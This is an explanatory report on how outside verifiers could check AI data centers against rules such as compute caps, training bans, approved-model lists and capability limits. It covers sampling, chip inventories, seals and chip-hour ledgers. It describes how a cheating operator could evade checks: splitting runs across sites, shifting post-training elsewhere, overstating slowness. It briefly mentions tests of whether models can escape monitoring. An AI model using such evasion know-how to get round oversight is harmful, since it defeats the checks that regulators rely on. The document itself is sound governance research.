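# Verifying that a data center is not used for dangerous AI development or deployment

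## What must be shown about a data center, and why it is hard

An AI data center is a building full of computers that train and run AI models. Verifying one means establishing, from the outside, what work those computers did. Verification would be needed wherever a law or an agreement between states forbids some of that work, such as training a model beyond a set size or running a model that no regulator has approved. The operator, the company or state that owns and runs the building, would issue a declaration of what its chips did and when. The verifier, an outside party that does not assume the declaration is true, would check it.

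Verification focuses on data centers because the computing power behind the leading models fills buildings, while data and algorithms are hard to track because they copy easily and fit on a disk. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief from June 2025, adds that states can measure computing power and restrict access to it, and that TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

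### Chips, pods and three networks

The basic unit of the data center is the AI chip, a processor that performs enormous numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Several chips sit in a server, along with ordinary processors, memory and network cards. Servers are stacked in racks, and one or more racks make up a pod, a group of dozens to a few hundred chips with links so fast that they can work almost as one processor. Pods exist because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves, are spread across many chips, which must constantly exchange intermediate results. Switches connect the pods to one another, and a few fiber cables connect the building to the outside world. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), puts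 the leading edge of AI development at close to hundreds of thousands of chips by early 2025.

An AI data center has three networks. The frontend network connects to the outside and carries users' requests, the model's answers, and the commands engineers use to start and stop jobs. The compute network connects the chips to each other and carries the raw numbers of a calculation in progress. The storage network connects the chips to the disks that hold training data and saved models. The network vendor Juniper makes the same division in its *AI Use Case and Reference Design*, but Cankaya warns in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that there is no standard layout and that some operators run storage and frontend traffic through shared switches. A verifier therefore has to trace the cables in each data center.

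The networks also differ in how much an observer could learn from them. According to Cankaya, the frontend carries relatively little traffic but most of the meaningful information, including what users asked the machines to do and what the machines produced. Storage traffic shows which datasets and models the chips loaded. The compute network moves far more data than the frontend, but nearly all of it is numbers that mean little without the rest of the calculation.

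### How training and inference load the hardware

Pre-training is the first stage of making a model and usually the largest. The chips divide a batch of text among themselves, and the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word). The chips then use the errors to compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust each weight. They pool their gradients, update the weights and start on the next batch, repeating this for weeks or months. Because the chips have to stay in step, computing alternates with bursts of communication. The system also periodically saves a copy of the weights to storage, but hardly any data needs to leave the building.

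Inference means running a finished model, which involves no gradients and does not change the weights. It starts with prefill, in which the chips read the whole prompt at once, followed by decode, in which they produce the answer token by token. Chips that share one copy of the model still need fast links to each other, but they don't need to communicate with chips that hold other copies.

Training a model involves moving far more data than running it does. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, yields 200 gigabytes of gradients at every training step, while a thousand-token answer takes up a few kilobytes. The first figure is tens of millions of times larger, though engineers can shrink it by compressing the gradients or exchanging them less often. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) bases one of its more hopeful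 proposals on this gap. Each group of chips would get an outside link with enough bandwidth for text but too little for gradients.

Electricity use distinguishes training from inference less clearly. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026), a study of data centers and the power grid, assigns training a load factor (average power divided by peak power) of 98.68% and inference one of 92.28%. These figures come from a load-generating tool, not meters, so they reflect what engineers expect, and even the expected gap is narrow. Finer measurements pick up the alternation between computing and communication during training, but other work can produce the same pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested three decision rules on five loads that were not training, including a stream of inference requests that rose and fell at regular intervals. Every rule classified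 all five as training in at least 97% of traces.

Mistaking training for inference is more worrying, and this can happen in post-training, which covers everything done to shape a model after pre-training. Some of it is fine-tuning, which looks like pre-training on a smaller scale. Much of the rest is reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a task, such as writing a computer program. A test or another model scores the attempts, and an update makes the better ones more likely. Generating the attempts is physically the same as inference, since the chips do the same prefill and decode with the weights temporarily fixed. It takes up much of the computing because the model produces long attempts one token at a time. A sensor on the servers doing this work would register inference. The work can be recognized as training because the text goes into an update instead of to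 a customer, and because new weights keep arriving.

Much of what the verifier has to look for therefore depends on which phases a rule allows. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, distinguishes two kinds of verification. Inference-only verification would establish that the chips run permitted models and do nothing else. Training verification would check that training stays within agreed limits, which is technically harder but lets some training continue. Lui sees interest shifting towards inference-only verification and argues against pursuing it alone.

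### Two claims: truthful and complete

Whatever the rule, the operator's declaration must be truthful and complete. It is truthful if the chips did the listed work with the listed models, data and code, and complete if they did nothing else. An operator that declares an approved model but serves a modified one has made an untruthful declaration. If an operator declares a pod idle while the pod trains a model, its declaration is incomplete, even if everything it reported about the other pods is accurate.

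Truthfulness and completeness call for different evidence. To test truthfulness, a verifier can pick an entry and check it, for example by re-running the computation and comparing results. Completeness means that nothing was left out, which no single entry can establish. The usual approach is to work out how much computing the data center could have done, subtract what the verifier has confirmed, and check whether the remainder is large enough for a violation. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours over a 30-day month. If the verifier confirms 95% of them, 360,000 remain, which is as much as 500 chips provide by running nonstop for the month. Whether that remainder is tolerable depends on what the rule forbids.

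This division comes from Baker and colleagues, who split the problem further. An honest declaration can still describe forbidden work, so somebody has to test the declared models and data against the rule. An operator might also own a second data center that nobody knows about, and inspecting the known one cannot solve that problem. Baker and colleagues reason that the whole arrangement detects violations about as well as its weakest part, because a cheating operator will choose the route where it is least likely to get caught. They allow for one exception, in which an operator falsifies a little of its declared work and also runs a little undeclared work, so that each amount stays under the threshold but the sum exceeds it. One remedy they suggest is to set each check's threshold at half the overall limit.

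Small violations are especially hard to detect. Baker and colleagues consider only workloads that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months, partly because methods based on sampling and approximation struggle to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. A few servers running a dangerous model could fall within the margin of error.

### What an inspector in the room can see

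Looking around a site, the traditional method of arms inspectors, reveals very little about what computers are doing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) states that an inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without an array of special tools. Permitted and forbidden work run on the same chips and consist of the same operation, the multiplication of large tables of numbers. They differ only in what the numbers are, and the racks give off the same noise and heat either way. If an inspector asks to see a screen, the operator's software determines what it shows. The next job overwrites the chips' memory, so the work leaves little behind, and an inspector who visits on Tuesday cannot tell what ran on Monday.

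Inspectors who visit a data center can count chips, follow cables and notice equipment that should not be there. But Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, judge that inspections would probably need chips that log their own activity to detect unauthorized training. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a tamper-detecting power meter or link monitor added from outside can provide trustworthy readings but cannot verify the content of the computation. Baker and colleagues point out that testing the operator's public products would miss any model the operator uses only in private, and that a dishonest operator might recognize the test and behave well for its duration.

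Giving the inspector full access to the weights, code, training data, and users' conversations would settle most questions about the declared work. But it would also let the inspector copy the weights, which the operator most wants to protect. The weights are a file, and anyone who copies that file has the model.

### An operator that cheats only in secret

How strong the checks must be depends on the opponent. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes nearly the worst of both sides. The operator and the verifier are rival governments, each colluding with all its domestic companies. The operator wants to break the rules, and the verifier wants to steal weights, code and data. Either may have the best hackers in the world. Neither will trust a chip that the other made, or any monitoring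 device whose output it cannot watch.

One assumption makes the situation manageable: both sides want to stay unseen. An operator that had stopped caring about exposure could simply throw the inspectors out. One that wants to remain in the agreement, and keep its benefits, can cheat only if it expects to get away with it. Cankaya takes the formal version from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating does not pay when

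P × C > G,

where P is the probability of detection, C the cost of getting caught and G the expected gain from cheating. If P is 95%, the cost has to be only slightly larger than the gain. If P is 10%, it has to be more than ten times the gain. The usual imbalance in security, where the attacker needs to succeed once and the defender every time, turns around, because a covert cheater has to stay hidden on every occasion and the verifier needs to catch it once.

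Engineers control only one term in the inequality. C depends on how other states would respond to a violation. G could become very large if a state came to believe that one secret training run would give it a decisive lead. No realistic penalty would then deter it, though detection would still be useful as a warning. Cankaya raises two further difficulties. First, a state can build a copy of the monitoring system and practice its attack on the copy until it works reliably. Second, the cause of an alarm may be unclear, since a record may fail to match because of cheating, a random memory error or a bug in the checking software. Deterrence weakens if the operator can dismiss every anomaly as a malfunction, but the agreement will not last long if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach.

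Verification must be designed to prevent theft of sensitive information as much as cheating. In Cankaya's scheme, the sensitive records never leave the operator's building. The verifier receives only commitments, which are short cryptographic fingerprints that lock in a record's contents without revealing them. It later picks some at random, and the matching records are examined in an isolated room on site. A verifier that tests a model for dangerous abilities must also keep its questions secret, because an operator that had seen them could prepare the answers.

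### How many records to check

A busy data center handles millions of requests a day, and re-running all of them would take a second data center. Random samples do most of the job at a tiny fraction of the cost. Let p be the share of records that are bad, meaning that they misdescribe the work or break the rule, and let the verifier draw n records at random. A single draw misses the bad ones with probability 1 − p. All n draws miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one is therefore

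P = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If 1% of the records are bad, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one bad record. If 0.1% are bad, the same confidence requires 3,000 checks. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for 95% confidence is three divided by the fraction of records that are bad. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) applies the same statistics to the related problem of information being smuggled out through a model's answers, and finds that 99% confidence requires 460 samples when 1% of messages are bad.

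The formula does not include the total number of records, so three hundred checks work as well for a billion records as for a million. This helps explain why random sampling underlies most verification regimes, including nuclear site inspections, as *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026) notes. But because p is a share, the same sample size becomes less strict as a facility grows. In a building with 100,000 chips, 0.1% of the work is as much as 100 chips can do.

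The operator also has to commit to its records before it learns which ones the verifier will check. Otherwise, it could doctor only those. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which proposes spot checks for customers who rent AI services, gives an example in which a cheating provider has altered 100 of 1,000 blocks of computation. A customer who checks only ten blocks at random catches the provider about 65% of the time. The provider has to decide whether to cheat before it knows which blocks will be checked.

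The formula assumes that every check of a bad record exposes it. If 1% of records are bad and a check exposes a bad one only half the time, 300 checks give a 78% chance of detection, and it takes about 600 to get back to 95%. If a forgery passes every check, no sample size will detect it. The formula also assumes that one bad sample is enough for the verifier to act. If one mismatch might be a glitch and the verifier wants a hundred bad samples before it acts, *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* calculates that the number of draws needed rises from 460 to 12,460.

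Sampling also assumes that the bad work is in the records. A training run that the operator never logged adds nothing to p, and the verifier could examine every record without finding it. Sampling can therefore test whether a declaration is truthful, but not whether it is complete. To check completeness, the verifier needs evidence that does not depend on the operator's records, such as a count of the chips, a measurement of the current they draw, or a copy of the traffic on their cables.

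### From proposals to prototypes

Research on verifying how data centers are used is recent. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed that chips log snapshots of the weights they hold, for inspectors to sample. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed ten verification methods, and Scher and Thiergart examined what it would take to show that known chips were not carrying out a large training run. Two long surveys followed in 2025, one by Baker and colleagues and one by Harack and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. Experts still disagreed widely about checks built into hardware, with estimates reported by the UN Scientific Advisory Board ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. In 2026 researchers began to build and test tools. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without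 Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a way to fingerprint everything that enters or leaves a data center, and *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tested on real AI chips whether narrow links separate training from inference. A workshop in May drew over 100 researchers and engineers, according to the recap *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November, Anthropic published *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), on cryptographic proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer. The same month Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to a chip's power supply and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The test involved a single chip, a small model, and an operator who did not adapt to the detector. Shih, Song and colleagues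 (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, call for more research and testing of mechanisms that vary in maturity. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a review from December 1, that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down, and that the tools under development would let them turn back on.

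## Turning "dangerous" into rules that can be checked

A verifier can measure the current a chip draws, the data that cross a cable and the time a job takes, but can't measure danger directly. How dangerous a model is depends on what people could do with it, how it behaves when nobody is steering it and how well the rest of the world can defend itself, and most of that lies outside the data center. An agreement therefore needs rules about something the verifier can measure that tends to go along with danger. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an ideal agreement might permit development only with an internationally approved safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. But they find such a rule hard even to discuss while AI safety is so poorly understood, so they analyze limits on the computing used for pre-training instead.

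A checkable rule that stands in for "dangerous" can forbid harmless work or permit harmful work. The second error is worse for verification, because an operator can follow the rule and pass every check while still doing dangerous work.

### A cap on training computing

The most studied rule limits the total arithmetic that goes into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the usual estimate is

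C = 6ND,

where C is the total in FLOP, N the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D the number of tokens it trains on. The 6 comes from counting operations. To process one token, the chips multiply each weight by a number and add the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. To compute the gradient they then work backward through the model, which takes about twice as much arithmetic, because they need to know how the error depends on each weight and also on each intermediate result. Inference needs only the first two operations, so it costs about 2N per token.

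Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under 10^26. The formula is approximate because it leaves out some arithmetic that grows with the length of the text. If each token passes through only part of the model, N should count only the parameters in that part. For reinforcement learning, the total is instead about 2N FLOP for each token the model generates plus 6N for each token it learns from.

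A verifier who does not know N and D can still calculate how much computation the data center could perform. Suppose it holds 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the peak for a chip rated at 10^15. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second. The table shows how long all or part of this data center would take to reach three FLOP totals.

| Chips in use | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
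|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2.9 days | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |

To reach 10^26 FLOP within a month, the operator would need nearly the whole building, so a verifier can rule out such a run by confirming that half the chips were doing something else. A run of 10^24 FLOP is far easier to hide, because it would need the whole building for only one night, or 1,000 chips (1% of the total) for a month. Over a full year the facility can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, of which the larger run would use 8% and the smaller one 0.08%. The monitoring must therefore be fine enough to detect the smallest violation that matters. The verifier can leave several percent of the year's chip-hours unexplained if only the larger run matters, but must explain more than 99.9% of them if the smaller one does.

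Two kinds of evidence would show a breach of a cap: a declared run whose parameters multiplied by its tokens exceed the limit, or enough unexplained chip time to fit a forbidden run. The unexplained time doesn't have to be continuous, because an operator can save a half-trained model and resume later. It can also be spread across several sites, and each site's records would show only its own share. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could share a large run this way, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

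A cap on training does not restrict inference, and it permits any fine-tuning, even for a harmful purpose, that keeps total computing below the limit. The cap also becomes less strict over time. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, points out that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less computing.

### Where the law draws the line

Laws already use such totals, though mostly to decide which developers have to report on their work. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review, the heaviest duties fall on developers that also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP.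 The facility in the example would cross that threshold in three days. Crossing either threshold brings extra duties but does not make the training illegal. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier-AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with California's as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

A verifier's task depends heavily on which computing counts toward the total. The law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California adds later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes to the original training run. A day of fine-tuning can therefore count as work on a regulated model if the starting weights already took 10^26 operations to train. To recognize such a case, the verifier needs to know where the weights came from as well as how many chip-hours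 were spent in the building. The definition on the California Department of Technology's website also covers developers who intend to use that much computing, and sensors cannot detect that intention.

California requires the department to review the definitions every year. Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* lists "external verifiability" among the factors the department must consider, so that parties other than the developer can tell whether a model is covered.

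The 10^26 FLOP threshold may already be too high. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the models it released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. On those figures, some of the year's most capable models fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, although a developer needs only one model above the threshold to count as a frontier developer.

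### Inference only

Another option is to forbid all training in the building. This single rule covers both pre-training and post-training, and the verifier doesn't have to add up a total, because any confirmed training is a breach. The evidence would be gradients passing between pods, weights that change from one day to the next, or newly saved models regularly going to storage.

A ban on training would apply to runs of any size. Fine-tuning a small model for an hour on one server would break it, and no monitoring system is likely to notice that, so the parties would still have to agree on how much undetected training they can accept. Reinforcement learning is even harder to detect because most of its computation looks like inference. The facility could even generate a model's attempts at a task and send them to a second site, which would use them to update the model. Every chip at the first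 site would then be running inference, as the rule requires, even though the site was part of a training system.

Scher and Thiergart list inference-only chips among the technologies whose development has to start early. With such chips, the verifier would mainly need to confirm which hardware is installed. But even a well-enforced inference-only rule lets operators use the models they already have for any purpose.

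### Approved models and forbidden uses

Under an approved-model list, the facility may run only models that a regulator has accepted. This rule mainly covers inference, but it also limits what an operator can gain from secret post-training, since a fine-tuned copy has different weights and is no longer the approved model. A breach would show up as weights that do not match the approved fingerprint, or as recorded answers that the approved model does not reproduce when given the same request. Ordinary updates also change the weights, so the regulator would need to approve new versions quickly, or operators would be in breach every time they fixed a bug.

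The list is only as reliable as the examination behind it. It also classifies models as safe or unsafe, when much depends on what users ask them to do. The same approved weights can help one customer defend a network and another break into it. Thousands of copies working together with software tools may also be able to do things that the regulator never saw one copy do. Scher and Thiergart regard monitoring all copies of a deployed model as critical to many policy goals, but difficult because the verifier would have to know about every copy. They see promise in using strong security to keep the weights inside one data center and then monitoring that data center closely.

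A list of forbidden uses comes closer to what people fear. It might prohibit designing biological weapons, attacking other people's computers, or using AI to develop stronger AI without human oversight. The list would apply to inference and could extend to post-training, where the practice tasks show which skills the operator is trying to teach the model. It would not stop anyone from pre-training a powerful general model.

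To check this rule, a person or a program has to read the text in the operator's private records, which the verifier could arrange only in an isolated auditing environment. The text does not always show whether a use is dangerous, because a chemistry student and a poisoner may ask for the same information, and a large project can consist of requests that each look innocent. The rule also doesn't cover any harm its drafters failed to foresee.

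### Required safety tests

A rule can instead require the operator to test each model after training and before deployment. The operator could breach this rule by having no test report, ignoring a failed test, or running a model that differs from the one tested.

Scher and Thiergart identify three main difficulties: ensuring that the right model is tested, protecting both sides' secrets during testing, and designing tests that work. For the first two, they propose trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that run only code both parties have approved, though they doubt that today's chips could withstand attacks by a determined state. Better chips would not help with designing tests. The science of evaluation is at an early stage, and they expect many important properties may remain beyond reliable testing even after the engineering problems are solved. A model can therefore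 pass every required test and still be dangerous in a way that none of them covered. A rule that applies only at release also doesn't cover what the operator does privately with the model beforehand.

California's law leaves much of the content to the companies. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes an arrangement in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims. Developers must publish a transparency report by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified frontier model. A data center inspector can check this rule easily, mostly by confirming that the report exists and describes the model on the machines. Passing this check is little evidence that the model is safe unless the standards behind the report are demanding. That may change, because in November 2026 the Governor of California's *Governor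 Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### A limit on measured capability

The last candidate is to measure a model's capabilities and forbid going past a set level. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on such limits and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that their post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

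They did suggest a yardstick, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for comparing developers by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a text it has never seen and, before each token, assigns a probability to every possible next one. If the tokens that actually follow had probabilities p1 to pn, then

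log-perplexity = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pn) / n.

This is also called the loss, and a lower value means better prediction. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen*, reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, on a collection of OpenAI's internal source code. With natural logarithms, that is a perplexity of about 2.7, which means the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 2.7 equally likely tokens.

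To measure perplexity, a verifier must run the model as it was at the end of pre-training and read its probabilities, so observing the building is not enough. The verifier must also be sure that these are the weights the operator trained and that the test text was not in the training data. Counting the chips, by contrast, gives an upper bound on training compute without access to the weights.

Even then the scores are hard to compare, because they depend on the test data and on how each developer divides text into tokens, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. They worry more about developers gaming the score. A model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite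 perplexity on ordinary text and could still be extremely capable. That trick would be easy to spot, but subtler versions probably exist, so auditors would have to read the training code and data and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. It may also be unclear what counts as gaming, for example if a company has technical reasons to train its model on something other than predicting the next token.

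The larger objection is that perplexity reflects only pre-training. On Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same despite being almost three years apart, and most of the progress between them came from post-training. A cap slightly beyond GPT-4's level would have allowed most of that progress.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's December 4 reply, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, and Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could encourage developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may bring its own safety risks. Radar Digital, which reports that warning, also gives figures showing how much capability can rise while loss stays the same. Claude 3.5, 3.6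 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its reasoning model o3 but a much lower index score, 137 against 149. These comparisons are loose because the two companies measured loss on different data and the index scores came from different test setups, though the three Claude models at least come from one developer.

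In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov found that among openly downloadable models, reasoning models built on base models of equal perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same is true at the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a cap, provided a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would prefer to combine it with limits on research into better training methods, because unused discoveries could accumulate under a cap and cause a sudden jump once someone lifts or breaks it.

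Kaplan instead proposes combining tests of the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can escape monitoring, and measures of the share of AI development work that AI does itself. Independent evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. This approach would detect gains from post-training that perplexity misses, but it would require far more from the operator than a chip count does. Any limit on capability also applies only to models the verifier knows about, so an operator could evade it by training a model in secret.

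### How coarse a rule can be

Researchers disagree about whether measuring total compute is enough for verification. Scher and Thiergart target large training runs because the size of pre-training is sometimes a proxy for risk, policy already focuses on it, and it makes the problem easy to divide into steps. The steps are finding the chips, excluding facilities that are too small, and accounting for the chip-hours of the rest. Much of this requires little knowledge of the operator's models. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may later have to address post-training or inference.

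Cankaya expects aggregate figures on computing use to be insufficient against an operator that cheats in secret. Inspectors who know only how many FLOP went into a model, or what share of a building's computing was training, can tell little about whether the work followed more specific rules. Cankaya's design therefore has to identify individual workloads, with evidence precise enough that an operator cannot pass off one job as another. Such evidence also remains useful when rules change. If the records show each workload's inputs and outputs, inspectors can later screen them for something nobody was looking for at the time, whereas they can use a FLOP total only for its original purpose.

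Anthropic's disclosure is evidence for Cankaya's side. The next day, backslashN (2026) noted in the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* that the company's figures include post-training, and called them bad news for agreements that depend on verifying computing. One such proposal, Plan A, assumed that new training methods could safely be made public because inspectors would be monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. If 10^26 FLOP or less is enough for a leading model, inspectors would have to monitor many more clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covers most of the year's Claude models but not necessarily the strongest, which may well have used more.

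A cap on total compute can still be a useful first rule, because it limits the largest computation an operator could run and the verifier can start checking it early. But the cap has to fall as training methods improve. At 10^26, the verifier of the example facility can tolerate several percent of unexplained time over a year, but at 10^24 it has to account for nearly every chip-hour, which requires much of the detailed evidence that a coarse rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

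## Accounting for every chip and its computing time

To check compliance with any rule, the verifier first needs to know how many AI chips the data center holds and how much computing they could have done. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) concludes that rules on data center computing cannot be verified today, but probably could be after a few years of intense work. Much of the early on-site work follows routines that nuclear inspectors already use.

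### Inventory, design checks and seals

A nuclear facility has to give the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, a list of its nuclear material that states the type, quantity, form and location of each item and any changes since the last report. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, outlines an equivalent confidential inventory for a data center, covering chips, ordinary processors, server boards, memory, disks, network equipment and cooling systems. The operator would also have to declare the cabling, because it determines which chips can work together on one job. Krawec considers the idea sound but rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such a list.

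Inspectors then compare the building with its plans. The IAEA calls this design information verification and includes visits during construction, when a hidden room or pipe is easiest to spot. Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centers, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips. Inspectors would also look for concealed power cables and for backup generators without meters. The electricity supply and cooling plant provide a rough check on the number of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, equate 10 megawatts with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 100,000 chips of that class should need about 100 megawatts. If the building has wiring and cooling for 150 megawatts, the operator has to explain the difference.

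Next, inspectors count the servers and open a random sample of them. By the sampling formula given earlier, they need to identify about 3,000 chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry if 0.1% of the list is false. Identifying chips matters as much as counting them, because a newer chip listed as an older one adds computing power without changing the count. A chip's label is weak evidence if the manufacturer is colluding with the operator, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chip's performance with that of a known reference chip, or stripping it down layer by layer and scanning the circuits. The second method destroys the chip, so inspectors would use it sparingly.

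Once the verifier has an accurate inventory, it has to keep it accurate. Tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has opened a server, and cameras show whether chips have arrived or left. Data centers already have security cameras. Inspectors could review footage from the verifier's own cameras on site, so that none of it leaves the building. In Cankaya's design, the verifier continuously monitors the perimeter, the people who enter, the devices they touch and the cabling of its own instruments. It also makes random checks of the seals and of where devices came from. Cankaya doubts that seals alone would stop a capable state and assumes that people or cameras will have to guard the equipment for the foreseeable future.

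These controls require access to the building, its plans and the inside of its servers, but not to any weights, code or data. The operator will still worry about what the inspectors bring with them. Baker and colleagues propose borrowing another IAEA practice, letting a facility's owner take apart a random sample of the inspectors' measuring devices to check for unauthorized functions. Cankaya adds that the operator could insist on inspection teams of mixed backgrounds whose members watch one another.

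A failure would show up as a broken seal, a gap in the footage or a chip missing from the list. Each of these can also have an innocent cause, such as a rushed technician's mistake. Baker and colleagues class cameras and design checks as supplements to stronger methods, because each covers only part of the problem or leaves a clear way around it. None of them would reveal chips hidden at another site.

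Nuclear material accounting only partly works for chips. The IAEA compares the declared material with what its inspectors measured, and a shortfall may mean that someone has diverted some. Inspectors can count chips the same way, but the rules considered here concern how operators use chips' computing time, and merely owning chips does not break them. If a kilogram of plutonium goes missing in March, whoever finds it in April can still weigh it, whereas an hour of a chip's time leaves nothing to measure afterward. Even a perfect inventory therefore gives only an upper limit on how much computing took place.

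### Which machines the verifier can leave out

A data center also contains thousands of machines that are poorly suited to AI, such as the ordinary processors that manage storage. Koopmanschap and Barten limit their analysis to specialized AI chips and leave open whether ordinary processors and consumer graphics cards could also support a violation.

One way to decide which machines to exempt is to calculate how long they would need to break the rule. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each chip, a server with eight AI chips would take about ten years to reach a cap of 10^24 FLOP, but a hundred such servers working together would take only 36 days. The verifier should therefore add up the capacity of all the exempt machines and treat the sum as computing that might be hidden. A ban on all training, or a list of approved models, leaves much less room for exemptions,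 since one server could break either rule in an afternoon.

The operator has to declare machines that are too slow to train a model, even if the verifier ignores their processors, because they can still store a model. A disk server, for example, could hold a half-trained model between two secret training sessions.

The most reliable way to remove an AI chip from the accounting is to switch it off. In the control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten describe, the operator powers down any hardware that the verifier cannot account for, and the verifier keeps checking that it stays off. This check requires a meter and a seal, but no knowledge of the operator's software.

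### A ledger of chip-hours

For the chips that remain, the verifier can draw up a ledger of the kind outlined earlier, in which capacity less confirmed work leaves a remainder that could conceal a violation. Since the operator declares its work in FLOP and the capacity is in chip-hours, the verifier has to convert one into the other. Baker and colleagues use

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilization),

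where utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work.

The table applies this to the example facility of 100,000 chips over a 30-day month. The operator has declared 9 × 10^25 FLOP of training and inference, and the verifier has confirmed all of it. As before, the verifier assumes each chip worked at 40% of its peak of 10^15 FLOP per second.

| Entry | Million chip-hours |
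|---|---|
| 100,000 chips running nonstop | 72.0 |
| 2,000 chips switched off under seal | −1.4 |
| Confirmed work, at 40% utilization | −62.5 |
| Remainder | 8.1 |

The remaining computing time equals what 11,000 chips provide in a month. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The verifier can therefore rule out a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP that month, but not one of 10^25, even after confirming everything the operator declared.

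Utilization is the least reliable number in the ledger. If the operator is honest but its software is a little slow, so that the chips reached only 36% of their peak, the same work took 69.4 million chip-hours and only about 1.1 million are unexplained. The verifier can't simply accept the 36% figure, because a cheating operator would also claim to be slow. If the verifier assumes 36% when the chips really reached 40%, it attributes 6.9 million too many chip-hours to the work, enough to hide a run of 10^25 FLOP.

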